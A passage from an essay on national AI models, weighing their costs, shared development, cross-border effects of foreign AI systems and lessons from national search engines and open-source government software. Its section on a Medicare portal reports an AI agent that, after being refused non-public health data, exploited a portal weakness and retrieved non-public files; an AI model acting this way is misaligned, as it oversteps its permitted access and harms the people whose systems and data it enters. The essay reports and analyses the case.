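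The scarcest resource may be people who speak the language, have some training and can spend months on the work. Masakhane addresses this by requiring less training. Its 2020 paper on what it calls participatory research reported translation benchmarks for more than 30 languages, produced partly by contributors with no formal training in the field. Te Hiku Media's appeal for Māori recordings worked in a similar way. Both projects show that communities can create data that no company has bought, but they depend on goodwill, which is hard to sustain through years of routine checking.

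Governments have so far put little effort into filling this gap. Only one in five governments in CNAS's index backs a project with an explicit data component, and data projects made up 5 per cent of new projects in the first half of 2026.

### The case for adapting

Wayan Vota, who writes about technology in poorer countries, thinks most of those countries should not try to build models. In *We Must Help Countries Resist the Sovereign Generative AI Trap* (Vota, 2025), he notes that GPT-4 reportedly cost more than $100 million to train, and that the EU's supercomputing programme's budget is 2 per cent of what four American companies spent in six months. He estimates that perhaps 10 per cent of uses, such as military ones, need local control. For the rest, he recommends fine-tuning existing open models and becoming very good at applying them. His example is Intelehealth, which he calls "our"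 telemedicine platform. He says it halved the time to diagnosis using global models tuned to local conditions.

A country that wants an adequate model doesn't have to match the frontier, so the comparison with GPT-4 is weaker evidence than it seems. By the estimate here, A.X K1's chips would cost about a seventh as much. But even that is a lot for a poor country. Where a nurse earns $5,000 a year, $14.5 million would pay 2,900 nurses for a year, and Vota is surely right that few health ministers should choose the model.

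His division of uses is harder to accept, because he gives no basis for the 10 per cent and puts health care and education among the uses that don't need local control. A global model may well be better at diagnosis, but that doesn't mean its developer should decide what a school tells pupils about contraception, or what a clinic tells a woman who is eight weeks pregnant.

Adaptation can deal with some of this cheaply, because training on sample answers takes very little computing. Three passes over 5,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each come to 15 million tokens:

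6 × 8 billion × 15 million ≈ 7 × 10^17 operations

That takes about an hour on one H200 GPU. The expense is in finding people to write 5,000 good answers and deciding who can approve them. So a poor country with a widely used official language can afford to change the answers it knows it dislikes, even if it doesn't have the money to look for all the others it would dislike.

### Sharing a model

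Countries could jointly build a model that none of them could build alone. If twenty of them split the chip rental for A.X K1, each would pay about $725,000. Sharing a model might also help small languages, since a model trained on several related languages can often apply some grammar and vocabulary from the larger ones to the smaller ones.

Twenty European research institutes, companies and computing centres launched OpenEuroLLM in February 2025 to make open models for all the EU's official languages and several others. They announced a budget of €37.4 million, or less than €1.6 million for each of the 24 official languages. By comparison, South Korea will spend about $30 million on six months of chips for a single team. The gap is smaller than these figures suggest because OpenEuroLLM can also use Europe's public supercomputers, but Maltese and Irish will still have to share most of their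 resources with the other languages.

In Latin America, Chile's national AI centre leads Latam-GPT, with partner institutions across the region. Spanish and Portuguese give it plenty of text and hundreds of millions of possible users. Agreeing on values will be harder. Argentina, unlike El Salvador, allows abortion on request up to 14 weeks, so a single trained answer to the pregnant woman would impose one country's law on the other's citizens. The partners could avoid this by sharing only the expensive pretraining and letting each country write its own sample answers. They would still have to agree on the pretraining text, and speakers of Quechua or Mapudungun might find that neither the regional partners nor their own government had made them a priority.

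Pooling also needs governments to keep cooperating. Stanford FSI expects serious collective action problems in a more ambitious version, in which middle-sized powers develop an alternative to the American and Chinese systems. Each government would like the others to pay. The US government might also see the project as a threat and offer members separate deals to draw them away. A shared language model is less provocative than a rival industry, but a member that receives a good offer of free access could still decide that contributing is no longer worthwhile.

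### If only some can leave

South Korea and the United Arab Emirates can stop relying on the large developers, but their doing so wouldn't mean that anyone who still has to use a firm's models has authorized it to set the models' values.

Defenders of exit can reply that those who leave make it easier for others to follow. A.X K1 is free to download, and Masakhane's tests are available to anyone who adapts a model for Hausa. This answers part of Hirschman's worry about the customers who stay behind. But a Ghanaian ministry that adopts a Korean model has gained another foreign supplier, and it still needs staff, text and testers to adapt the model for its own use.

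The number of people without an alternative to a foreign developer's model depends on whether a country must train a model in each of its languages or can adapt an existing one. Papua New Guinea has more than 800 languages, and nobody is going to train a good chatbot in each of them soon. But its government could adapt the answers of a model that works in English, an official language there. Papua New Guineans who read English would then have an alternative to a foreign developer's values. Those who read only a small local language would still lack one, though the foreign chatbot probably doesn't serve them well either. They are more likely to encounter its values through a nurse or teacher who uses it in English.

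The claim to a mandate is strongest for people whose language is handled well by a closed model but not by any open model, as was true of Thai in the Seoul study. The closed model's developer has real influence over these people, and nobody can yet offer them a comparable alternative.

Roughly 125 countries have no project in CNAS's index, and lack of money alone would be a poor excuse for leaving them without one. Giving each of them $500,000 a year, enough for a small team, some computing and a start on local data, would cost about $62 million, a third of South Korea's yearly budget for "AI for All". In most of those countries the money would cover one or two languages, and producing the text and training the speakers would take years.

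## Effects of foreign AI systems that a local model does not stop

Suppose El Salvador found the money, chips and native speakers for a good national model, and its health ministry trained the model to give answers that most Salvadorans accept. Foreign AI systems would still affect Salvadorans. A consulate could use one to sort their visa applications, and an employer abroad could use another to reject their job applications.

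Economists call such effects externalities, meaning harms or benefits that a decision brings to people who had no part in it, such as factory smoke that drifts over neighbours' gardens. *Can there be a global demos?* (List and Koenig-Archibugi, 2009) mentions "cross-border policy externalities" in explaining why people see a need for global governance, and gives climate change and new forms of influenza as examples.

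A country that stops using a foreign AI supplier can still be harmed by the supplier's other customers. Stanford FSI reports that governments seeking sovereign AI have so far rarely focused their debates on cross-border dangers such as cyberattacks and rogue agents, which often seem remote compared with more immediate economic and political worries.

### Foreign systems that judge people

Until August 2020 the British Home Office used a program to rate visa applications green, amber or red. The program gave applicants a higher risk score if their nationality was on a confidential list kept by officials. Officials examined red applications more sceptically and refused more of them. The Home Office dropped the program after a British migrants' charity challenged it in court. The program was much simpler than a language model, but with either one, an applicant from a listed country would not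 improve her chances by using a chatbot made in her own country.

Social media companies also use software to judge what people in other countries post. During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, Meta wrongly removed many posts by Palestinians from Facebook and Instagram, and a Palestinian language model would not have prevented this. BSR, a consultancy that Meta hired to investigate, reported in 2022 that Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and that it wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content.

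### Machine-written text on the shared web

Foreign AI systems also affect a country through what its people read. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), Thompson and colleagues studied more than six billion sentences in 90 languages and found that machine translation makes up a large part of the web text in languages with little text online. Much of it seemed to come from low-quality English pages translated into many languages at once, probably to earn advertising money.

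National developers collect their training text from this same web. A ministry can at least decide whether to use a foreign model to write its sample answers, but it has no such control over what strangers post. To use invented numbers, take a language with 1.4 billion tokens online, of which machines wrote 40 per cent, or 560 million. Suppose a filter catches 80 per cent of the machine-written text and wrongly discards 10 per cent of the rest. The developer keeps:

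560 million × 0.2 + 840 million × 0.9 = 868 million tokens

The machine-written share falls to 13 per cent, but the developer loses 38 per cent of a collection that was already too small. Using only pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would exclude text by ChatGPT and later chatbots, but it would also exclude recent laws and medical guidance, and older machine translations would remain.

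It is harder to say how much of a foreign developer's values such text carries. A clumsily translated recipe carries very little, but a page of pregnancy advice written with a Californian chatbot may carry a good deal. That page can influence both a Salvadoran who reads it and a model trained on it.

### Residents who go on using foreign assistants

A woman who prefers a French chatbot's answer to her ministry's has made her own choice, so the answer's effect on her is not an externality. But her nurse's choice of chatbot can create one, because it can affect her care and she had no part in it.

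In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government on a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. The report cited works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o. The welfare recipients had no say in that choice. An Australian national model would have made no difference unless Deloitte had chosen to use it, and it might have invented references too.

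### An agent in a Medicare portal

AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, can affect a country where nobody has chosen to use them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI was running the agent internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it found a weakness in a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

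OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Its security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It sent an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Government staff noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct consequences minor, but he was angry about the delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

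Even if Australia had run a national model in every public office, the agent would still have found the same portal. It would have helped if the server had been better secured, or if OpenAI had kept an agent without its usual safeguards off the open internet.

### Values, use and failure

One way to test whether one of these effects comes from a model's values is to ask if it would remain had local people chosen those values and nothing else changed. Deloitte's false references would remain, because no developer wants a model to invent references. The bad translations would remain too, and both are failures that also affect people in California.

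In the moderation case, some of the removals were errors, but Meta had also decided what counts as hostile speech and which language to police first. In the visa case, the values came from the British government rather than a software developer. Officials had decided that some nationalities were suspect, and a clerk could have applied the same rule by hand.

OpenAI describes the Medicare breach as a failure, saying that its models "took actions we did not intend". But training also influences how readily an agent gives up when it is denied access. With different training, this one might have stopped when it found that the health institute's data was off limits. OpenAI also had to decide how much risk its experiments could impose on outsiders, and it decided this for Australians without asking them.

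### Two principles about who should have a say

Political theorists disagree about whether people outside a country or company are entitled to a say in decisions that affect them. Under the all-affected principle, anyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to influence it. Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) gives the boldest version, and Lagerspetz's *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (2015) explains how he reached it. Often nobody can tell whom a decision affects until someone has made it. If OpenAI must choose whether to improve its model's medical advice in Spanish or Thai and picks Spanish, nothing changes for Thai speakers, but they had just as much at stake. The principle should therefore cover everyone whom any of the options could affect. Since a developer could spend the same money on almost anything, that is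 practically everyone. Goodin concluded that, ideally, almost everyone on earth would have a vote on almost every decision, wherever it is made.

He admitted that this was not feasible. Lagerspetz objects that the principle then doesn't help decide who should vote, which was its purpose. He also points out that including too many people can be as bad as including too few. If a thousand people have a real stake in a decision and a million others may vote on it, the million can outvote them. A clinic's patients in El Salvador could be outvoted in the same way if the whole world voted on what the clinic's chatbot should say about abortion.

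The all-subjected principle is narrower, because it gives a say only to people whom a state coerces. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, uses it to argue that foreigners should have a say in border controls, a claim he later defended against Miller. He argues that coercion always infringes personal autonomy, even if it leaves a person with plenty of good options, because it puts her under another's will. A state coerces people through acts, such as guards holding someone back at a border, and through threats of punishment. Abizadeh says his argument does not need the all-affected principle, though he does not reject it.

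Applied to AI, the two principles disagree about most of these effects.

| Effect | Claim if the test is being affected | Claim if the test is subjection to coercion | Would different values prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign state's software sorts visa applications | Yes | Yes, on Abizadeh's account | Often, but the values are the state's |
| A foreign platform removes posts | Yes | No | Partly |
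| Machine-written text fills the web | Yes, though each page does little | No | Partly |
| Residents use a foreign assistant at work | Yes, for their clients and patients | No | Only if the answer reflects the developer's values |
| An agent enters a foreign server | Yes | Probably not | Possibly |

Only the visa applicants have a claim under both, and critics dispute even that claim. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* argues that a state owes democratic justification only to people it coerces involuntarily and indefinitely. A tourist who applies for one visa would presumably not be owed that justification, but a refugee with nowhere else to go might be.

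The Medicare case is a problem for the all-subjected principle, because an agent that copies files doesn't threaten anyone or claim authority over them. Even if the agent had locked a hospital out of its own records, which would have taken away options, it would not have been exercising a state's power. So the principle gives Australians no claim, even though the case greatly alarmed their government. *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024) finds serious difficulties in even the best version of the principle and suggests treating it as part of the all-affected principle.

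In the later *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin argues that voting with our neighbours once made sense because we were almost certain to deal with them, often, on many subjects and in important ways. Distance no longer predicts very well whom we deal with like this. He proposes a higher tier of government with power only over matters that cross borders, in which everyone affected by those matters would have a vote.

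Goodin thinks one vote each would be fair in a world legislature that dealt with many subjects, because people with little at stake in one would have more at stake in another. But he warns that this balancing may not work in a body with a single purpose. An assembly that dealt only with AI would be such a body. Someone who consults a chatbot every day would have more at stake in almost every vote than someone who never does. If the assembly asked people how much they had at stake, they would have a reason to exaggerate. Goodin's argument therefore supports a general world legislature more than one for AI values, and the general one is further from existing.

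### Films, factories and interest rates

Critics of the all-affected principle can point out that people have always lived with effects from abroad. American films influence how young people in Manila talk and dress. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, borrowers in Ghana may pay more. Yet hardly anyone thinks Filipinos should vote on American film scripts or Ghanaians should vote on who sits on the Federal Reserve's board.

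Outsiders affected by factories have sometimes won compensation and regulation. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. An international tribunal ordered Canada to pay for the damage and set rules for running the smelter. The farmers got no vote in Canada, and it is hard to see how one would have helped them. The 2007 article concedes that international law and public economics give affected people less than a power to decide. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* adds that advocates of global democracy do not explain clearly enough what is wrong with being affected.

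The objection holds when AI systems fail. Australians want OpenAI's agents to stay out of their servers and want to be told quickly when one gets in, but they don't need a vote on the company's Model Spec for either. Deloitte's refund was also a form of compensation, though it went to the government and not to welfare recipients.

Compensation is a less convincing remedy for effects that come from a model's values, because it requires some agreement about what counts as harm. Agreement is easier when the damage is something a tribunal can count, such as dead trees. If a foreign chatbot tells a Salvadoran woman where she could end her pregnancy, her government may say that the chatbot harmed the country, while she may say that it helped her. Lagerspetz warns against counting "nosy" preferences about other people's lives as harms, and much of the government's complaint might rest on such preferences.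 Paying damages to either side would not settle whose standard the chatbot should have used.

Assistants also differ from films. A film lasts two hours and viewers know it is a story, while a person may consult an assistant every day about her health, her job and her children's homework. On Goodin's four measures, the developer is therefore closer to a neighbour than to a film studio. But foreign interest rates score about as high on these measures. Goodin would probably accept that Ghanaians deserve a say in those too, but anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt his test.

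People can also have some influence over a decision without a vote. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, note that many theorists apply the principle to companies as well as governments, and that people can have influence by speaking at a hearing or through a rule that makes decision-makers review the effects on outsiders. In the weakest version of the principle, if a decision seriously affects people who cannot influence it, someone should investigate. The problem may turn out to be a violation of their rights rather than their lack of a vote. BSR's review of Meta was roughly this kind of investigation. It came after the fact and Meta paid for it, but Meta agreed to follow some of its recommendations. For Salvadorans who encounter a foreign model's values in text and advice they did not ask for, a right to such a review by someone other than the developer seems a more reasonable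 demand than a vote.

### What national law can reach

A government can do a good deal at home without an international body. It can require clinics to tell patients when they use an AI system, make local employers responsible for the software that screens applicants, and hold consultants to their contracts. It can also bar a foreign service. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. ChatGPT returned with new privacy controls and a check on users' ages. But Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that Italians quickly turned to tools to bypass the block. The output of Italian programmers fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

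Late in 2026 Australia announced a plan aimed at companies like OpenAI. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a new regulator could impose large penalties on developers that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The government is also considering a crime of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a model causes harm that its company took no reasonable steps to prevent. The government expects to bring its AI standards to parliament in 2027, and it wants companies to train models in Australia, partly because it thinks this would give it more influence over them.

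The plan will probably come too late to cover the Medicare breach. Australian police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, although several Australian AI experts wanted a prosecution. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a copy of a press report, states that the agent broke no current law. Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked him about this.

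Australia can probably influence a company like OpenAI because it is a rich market, but Cyprus Mail reports that the US government has already criticised its rules on American technology companies, including its ban on social media for children under 16. El Salvador would have less bargaining power. Neither country can tell a British consulate how to rank visa applications, or order a website in Texas to stop publishing machine-written Spanish.

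Laws that reach abroad also raise the reverse problem, because they bind foreigners who had no say in them. The EU's AI Act covers some foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output, and an Australian crime of failure to prevent could apply to decisions made in San Francisco. Goodin notes that states have long claimed the power to punish foreigners abroad for acts such as counterfeiting the state's currency, and that the all-subjected principle would give those foreigners a vote on such laws. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's engineers could claim a say in the Australian law.

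Open-weight models are the hardest foreign systems to regulate. A regulator can fine OpenAI, but it may never identify a person abroad who downloads a model, removes its safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital. *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release from the campaign group Australians for AI Safety, reports a survey of experts in which 80 per cent called Australia's measures against unauthorised actions by AI agents inadequate, and 86 per cent said the same of its measures against the misuse of open weights. Because nobody can recall a downloaded copy, a ministry can keep using a model against its supplier's wishes, and so can an attacker.

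## What national search engines and open-source government software showed

A national model can change the answers people get only if they use it and somebody keeps maintaining it. Governments have tried to replace dominant foreign products before, and the results give some idea of when people use a domestic alternative.

### Two engines that governments wanted

In 2005 Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schröder, then the leaders of France and Germany, announced Quaero, a European competitor to Google. The French electronics company Thomson led the consortium. Germany soon left to start its own programme, Theseus, which ran from 2007 to 2012. In 2008 the European Commission approved €99 million of French state aid for Quaero. heise's *Search engine initiative aims to build EU search* puts the cost of the two programmes at about €400 million and reports that they produced patents and publications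 but no marketable web index.

Lack of money can hardly explain this, since the head of a current European project told heise that a search engine would cost about €50 million. Quaero mostly paid for research into tools for indexing text, pictures and sound. Each partner could use its share of the research in its own business, so probably none had much reason to run a search engine for the public.

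Rostelecom, Russia's state-controlled telecoms company, launched a search engine called Sputnik in May 2014, reportedly after spending about $20 million. Russians already had a good domestic search engine in Yandex, which had 62 per cent of the country's search traffic, compared with Google's 28 per cent. Sputnik had 0.01 per cent at the end of its first week. In January 2017 Yandex was still getting about 32,000 times as much traffic as Sputnik, and Rostelecom later closed Sputnik to the public.

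### Engines that got there before Google

Seznam started in the Czech Republic in 1996, Yandex in Russia in 1997 and Naver in South Korea in 1999. All three were private businesses, and they won their users before Google was strong in their languages. Yandex coped well with Russian, in which a noun can have a dozen forms. Korean web pages were scarce, so from 2002 Naver invited users to answer one another's questions on its site. In *‘유튜브가 1위 아니었어?’ 한국인이 가장 많이 찾는 플랫폼 ‘네이버’였다*, 박 attributes Naver's continued popularity to the way it combines search with news, blogs, forums, maps, shopping and mail.

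Two measurement companies disagree on whether Naver still leads. The table gives their percentages, as reported by 노 in *네이버 검색 점유율 63%…구글 제치고 압도적 1위* and by 차 in *설마 했는데…“이러다 한국 진짜 망한다” 국민 포털 ‘초유의 일’, 1위 뺏겼다*.

| Period | Measured by | Naver | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | InternetTrend | 58.1 | 33.0 |
| 2025 | InternetTrend | 62.9 | 29.6 |
| September 2025 | StatCounter | 40.6 | 49.6 |
| December 2025 | StatCounter | 42.3 | 48.1 |

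InternetTrend uses logs from Korean websites, whose visitors may be more likely to use Naver. It still put Naver's share at 63.7 per cent in July 2026, according to 정 (2026), in *네이버, 모바일앱 이용자 구글에 첫 역전⋯AI가 검색 포털 대체하나[종합]*. But in the same month Google's app passed Naver's in monthly users for the first time since that count began in 2021, by 47.0 million to 46.8 million. A business professor quoted by 정 points out that Google's search comes preinstalled on Android phones, while people have to download Naver's app.

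Google's preinstallation on Android phones also hurt Yandex in Russia and Seznam in the Czech Republic, and the outcome depended partly on how soon a regulator acted. Estimates of Yandex's share of Russian searches in 2014 and early 2015 range from 51 to 62 per cent. Yandex complained to Russia's competition authority, which ruled against Google in 2015. A 2017 settlement required Google to let Russian Android users choose their search engine, and Yandex's share on those phones rose. Seznam handled well over half of Czech searches in the late 2000s but less than a fifth by the early 2020s. The European Commission fined Google over Android in 2018, after most Czechs had already switched to Google, and in 2020 Seznam demanded about 9 billion crowns in damages from Google.

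Naver had some protection too. For years, South Korea refused to let Google export detailed map data, which kept Google Maps weak in a country where many searches are for places. This was much milder than blocking Google, and Naver still had to compete for users.

Naver, a strong national search engine, has not kept Koreans away from foreign chatbots. ZDNet Korea's *[AI는 지금] 전통 검색 25% 감소 전망…챗GPT·제미나이, 이용자 습관 바꿨다* reports surveys of 1,000 people in which the share who had used ChatGPT in the past three months rose from 39.6 per cent in March 2025 to 54.5 per cent in December. Naver's share fell only from 85.3 to 81.6 per cent, so most people who took up ChatGPT seem to have kept using Naver.

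### More say, or another controller?

Search is a closer precedent than office software for how AI firms set values, because whoever ranks the results influences what people find out. Koreans have two strong search engines, so they can switch between Naver and Google if they dislike one's ranking, but nobody elects the people who write either company's ranking rules.

Koreans have had some influence through their government. In 2020 Korea's competition authority fined Naver about 26.7 billion won for adjusting its algorithms to favour its own shopping and video services. Naver fought the decision in court. A year later the authority fined Google more than 200 billion won over Android. In both cases Korea relied on its own law and the size of its market, and didn't need to own either company.

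Domestic ownership did not guarantee answers that matched the official Korean view either. 차 reports that in October 2025, the Korean company Naver showed AI summaries at the top of Korea's most popular search page that called the Dokdo islets "Japanese territory" and "a disputed area". GPT-4's milder answer about Dokdo had been one of Koreans' reasons for building their own models. Naver's summaries were presumably mistakes, which the company had good reason to correct.

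Russia's domestic search engine, Yandex, made its users easier for the state to control. Since 2017, Russian law has held large news aggregators responsible for anything they carry that doesn't come from registered media, so Yandex's news page came to carry mostly stories the authorities could accept. Yandex sold its news service in 2022. In 2024 its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to Russia-based investors, which gave the Kremlin more control. A Russian who wanted independent reporting on the war in Ukraine was better off with Google, even though Russians have no say in how Google is run.

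### The index that Qwant and Ecosia are building

The French search engine Qwant, launched in 2013, and the German search engine Ecosia long depended on results from Microsoft and Google. In November 2024 they announced a joint venture, European Search Perspective (EUSP), to build their own index, the database of web pages that a search engine draws on. Ecosia's founder told DW that Europeans needed to make sure "nobody can blackmail us".

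They had good reason to hurry, because Microsoft closed its search interface to outside developers in 2025 and Google will close its own in January 2027 (ten Houten, 2026, *European search API staan fills gap left by Google and Microsoft*). EUSP estimates that Google and Microsoft's Bing answer 96 per cent of European searches and Yandex another 3.5 per cent, which leaves one search in 200 for all other indexes combined.

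The index is behind schedule. DW reported a plan to start in France at the beginning of 2025 and in Germany later that year. It launched in France in August 2025, with a target of answering half of French queries by the end of the year, according to heise's *Ecosia and Qwant launch web search via European index*. In 2026, Ecosia's *EUSP search results are now live in Germany* reported that the index served most of the company's French traffic and would answer most German queries by the end of the year. In late November ten Houten still described the index as far from complete.

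EUSP has mainly asked governments for customers. The Brussels Times' *Europe's Google?* reports that each EU member state can pay EUSP for a national index, or get one free by making Qwant or Ecosia the default search engine throughout its public administration. The European Parliament planned to make Qwant the default on its computers from 4 June 2026, though members can change the setting, according to Cakirtekin (2026) in *EU Parliament drops Google for French search engine*. Public research money has been less dependable. OpenWebSearch.eu, a group of 14 research institutions building an open index with €8.5 million from the EU, was about to run out of funding in March, according to heise.

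If the index succeeds, Europeans will have a supplier subject to European law. Ecosia says it will also be able to "prioritize the things that matter to us and our users", but doesn't explain how users would tell it what those things are.

### Munich's Linux years

Most government desktops run Microsoft's Windows and Office. The best-known attempt to leave them began in 2003, when Munich's city council decided to move to Linux, a free operating system that thousands of programmers around the world maintain. Microsoft had reportedly cut its price by about a third to keep the contract. A believable threat to leave can therefore win concessions, though in this case Microsoft offered a lower price and not changes to how Windows worked.

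The project, LiMux, produced its first release in 2006. By 2012 Munich had moved 12,600 of its 15,500 desktops (81 per cent) to LiMux and claimed to have saved more than €10 million compared with staying on Windows. In a study for Microsoft, Hewlett-Packard estimated the cost of LiMux at about €60 million, against €17 million for Windows. The city rejected this, partly because Hewlett-Packard had assumed that Munich would keep using old versions of Microsoft's software.

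Staff complained about documents whose layout changed when other authorities opened them and about specialist programs that ran only on Windows. A mayor who took office in 2014 shared their doubts. Consultants from Accenture, a Microsoft partner, later found that much of the trouble came from the way the city organised its IT departments rather than from Linux. In November 2017 the council voted to return to Windows by 2020, at a cost of nearly €50 million for the new desktops. A new coalition took over in May 2020 and announced that it would prefer free software.

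The reversals were expensive, but they show a kind of control that Microsoft's customers don't usually have. Munich's elected council chose the software, abandoned it and then partly reversed that decision. Few residents probably voted on the basis of the city's software, but they could remove the politicians who had chosen it.

### Schleswig-Holstein tries again

Schleswig-Holstein, Germany's northernmost state, is now attempting a larger switch to open-source software. It covers the state administration's 60,000 computers, according to *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig* (Niemeyer, 2026). The state started introducing LibreOffice, a free set of office programs, as its standard in 2024 and finished moving its email system in October 2025, according to SAT.1 REGIONAL's *Dirk Schrödter erhält dänischen digitalen Freiheitspreis*. It began to replace Windows on a larger scale only after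 that. Hardwareluxx's *Kein Windows mehr* reports that by September 2026 more than 200 employees of the state chancellery were working on Linux, while about 20 workplaces stayed on Windows because of specialist applications.

heise's *Goodbye, Microsoft* gives the government's figures for 2026: more than €15 million saved on licences, against one-off costs of €9 million. On those numbers the switch would pay for itself in about seven months, although lost working time doesn't appear in them. Outside the tax administration, nearly 80 per cent of workplaces had moved to LibreOffice by late 2025. Kianusch Stender, an opposition member of the state parliament, replied that far fewer than 80 per cent of employees could work with it properly. Munich had converted a similar share of its desktops five years before it turned back, so the percentage is a poor guide to whether the change will last.

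In a survey of 2,700 state employees published in October 2026, 49 per cent viewed the change positively (ntv, *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv*, 2026). Four companies that sell open-source software paid for the survey (t3n, *So viele der Beschäftigten sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv*, 2026). Even so, the result suggests that many employees were still unconvinced two years after LibreOffice arrived.

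The minister in charge, Dirk Schrödter, listed the obstacles in a 2025 presentation, *Open Innovation & Open Source @ Schleswig Holstein*: specialist programs with Microsoft software deeply embedded in them, exchanging documents with other states and the federal government, and getting staff to change their habits. Munich had struggled with all three. The motive has changed, since many German politicians now see dependence on American companies as a security risk as well as an expense.

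### Kerala's schools

The Indian state of Kerala has used free software for longer than Munich did. Its school computing project began in 2001. Computing became a compulsory subject in 2003, and the first free programs followed in 2005, according to The News Minute's *Kerala govt saves Rs 300 crore as schools switch to open source*. The schools dropped commercial software entirely in 2007. The system now covers more than 16,000 public schools, according to Open Source For You's *NLSIU Hails Kerala's KITE as India's Benchmark Model for Open Source Transformation* (2025), which reports on a law school's favourable case study.

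KITE, the state agency that runs the project, claims savings of ₹30 billion, roughly $340 million. The Hindu reports that this is based on a licence fee of ₹150,000 per computer, which implies about 200,000 machines. The fee seems to be based on the assumption that every school would otherwise have bought commercial programs for video editing, mapping and much else. Firstpost's *Free Software Saves Kerala Schools Rs 11 Crore* (2017) gives an estimate of at least ₹110 million for 11,065 machines, or about ₹10,000 each. At that rate, 200,000 machines would have saved ₹2 billion, a fifteenth of KITE's figure.

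There is better evidence that the project lasted than that it saved money. KITE customised the programs, trained the teachers and built the curriculum around the software. Giet, who helps develop the educational program GCompris, describes it in *GCompris meets KITE in Kerala* (2025) as the main software in the computing textbooks for the first four classes. A future government that wanted to return to Windows would therefore have to rewrite the textbooks. Kerala's pupils also had no earlier habits to give up, whereas Munich's officials had used Microsoft's programs for years.

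### When a late alternative gets used

Most national AI models resemble Sputnik more than Naver, because they arrived after people had started using ChatGPT. They also have less of a language advantage than Yandex and Naver had early on. In the Seoul study, GPT-4o outperformed Naver's own model on knowledge of Korea. National models may still have an advantage in languages such as Khmer and Burmese, which the large developers' models handle less well.

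Kerala and Schleswig-Holstein were also late, but they chose the software for their own schools and offices, so they didn't have to persuade the public one person at a time. A national model probably has the best chance in the same kinds of places, such as public clinics, schools and ministries. The government also most needs a mandate there, because people can't easily pick a different model.

Being allowed to choose an alternative isn't enough. Roth (2026) reports in *Wie Open Source in die Schulen kommt* that only three of 56 schools in Lübeck, a city in Schleswig-Holstein, opted for open source. He thinks schools switch when they have enthusiasts on the staff, a helpful administration and political support.

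Purchasing rules can turn political support into regular income for suppliers. German officials used to say that procurement law hardly let them ask for open-source software. *Microsoft-Lizenzen, Kostendruck, Open-Source-Strategie* reports that in July 2026 the German parliament's research service concluded that they may require it where they have an objective reason, such as security. In November six other German states agreed on a joint contract for a school platform based on software from Nextcloud, a company in Stuttgart. Its founder, Frank Karlitschek, said the company needed large public customers rather than subsidies, according to *Sechs Bundesländer starten Open-Source-Bildungsplattform*. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Quaero and Theseus are evidence for his claim, because both had subsidies but no customers waiting for a product.

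### How far weights resemble source code

Office software is an imperfect precedent for AI models because it doesn't generate answers to moral questions such as abortion. Governments' experience with it can show whether they manage to use and maintain an alternative, but not whether they can change an AI model's values.

Source code is also easier to change precisely than a model's parameters. If LibreOffice misplaces a table, a programmer can find the lines responsible, rewrite them and test the result. Llama's answer to a woman who is eight weeks pregnant isn't stored in any one line of its parameters, so a ministry that dislikes the answer has to retrain the model. Retraining can alter other behaviour, as it did when the Thai and Nordic adaptations lost some of Llama's refusals. But more people can help retrain a model than can repair source code, because a midwife who has never programmed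 can write good sample answers.

Open-source projects also receive improvements from outside. Kerala's system is a modified version of Ubuntu, a form of Linux, and KITE has moved it from Ubuntu's 2018 edition to the 2022 one. The newer release can run on about 300,000 school computers, according to the website It's FOSS. With each upgrade, KITE gets several years of other people's work and reapplies its own changes. An adapted model such as Krikri can't be updated this way, because the local changes are spread through the old model's parameters. Only the texts, sample answers and tests carry over to a new base model, so they may be more valuable in the long run than the adapted model.

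An open-source community can continue a project without the company that owns it. Munich began with OpenOffice, which the American company Oracle acquired in 2010. Many contributors distrusted Oracle, so they took the code and continued developing it as LibreOffice, which Schleswig-Holstein now uses. When Meta kept Muse Spark closed, nobody could continue Llama in the same way. People could retrain the existing versions, which were already ageing, but building a real successor would have required Meta's unpublished training data and a lot of computing power.

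A search engine has to keep revisiting web pages because they change constantly. If EUSP ran out of money, its results would be out of date within days. A ministry that lost its AI budget for a year could keep running its model offline, so a national model should survive political neglect better than a national search engine. Much of this advantage disappears if the model has to look up current information, because it then relies on a search index whose owner decides which pages it reads first. A clinic can avoid this by giving its model only approved medical documents.

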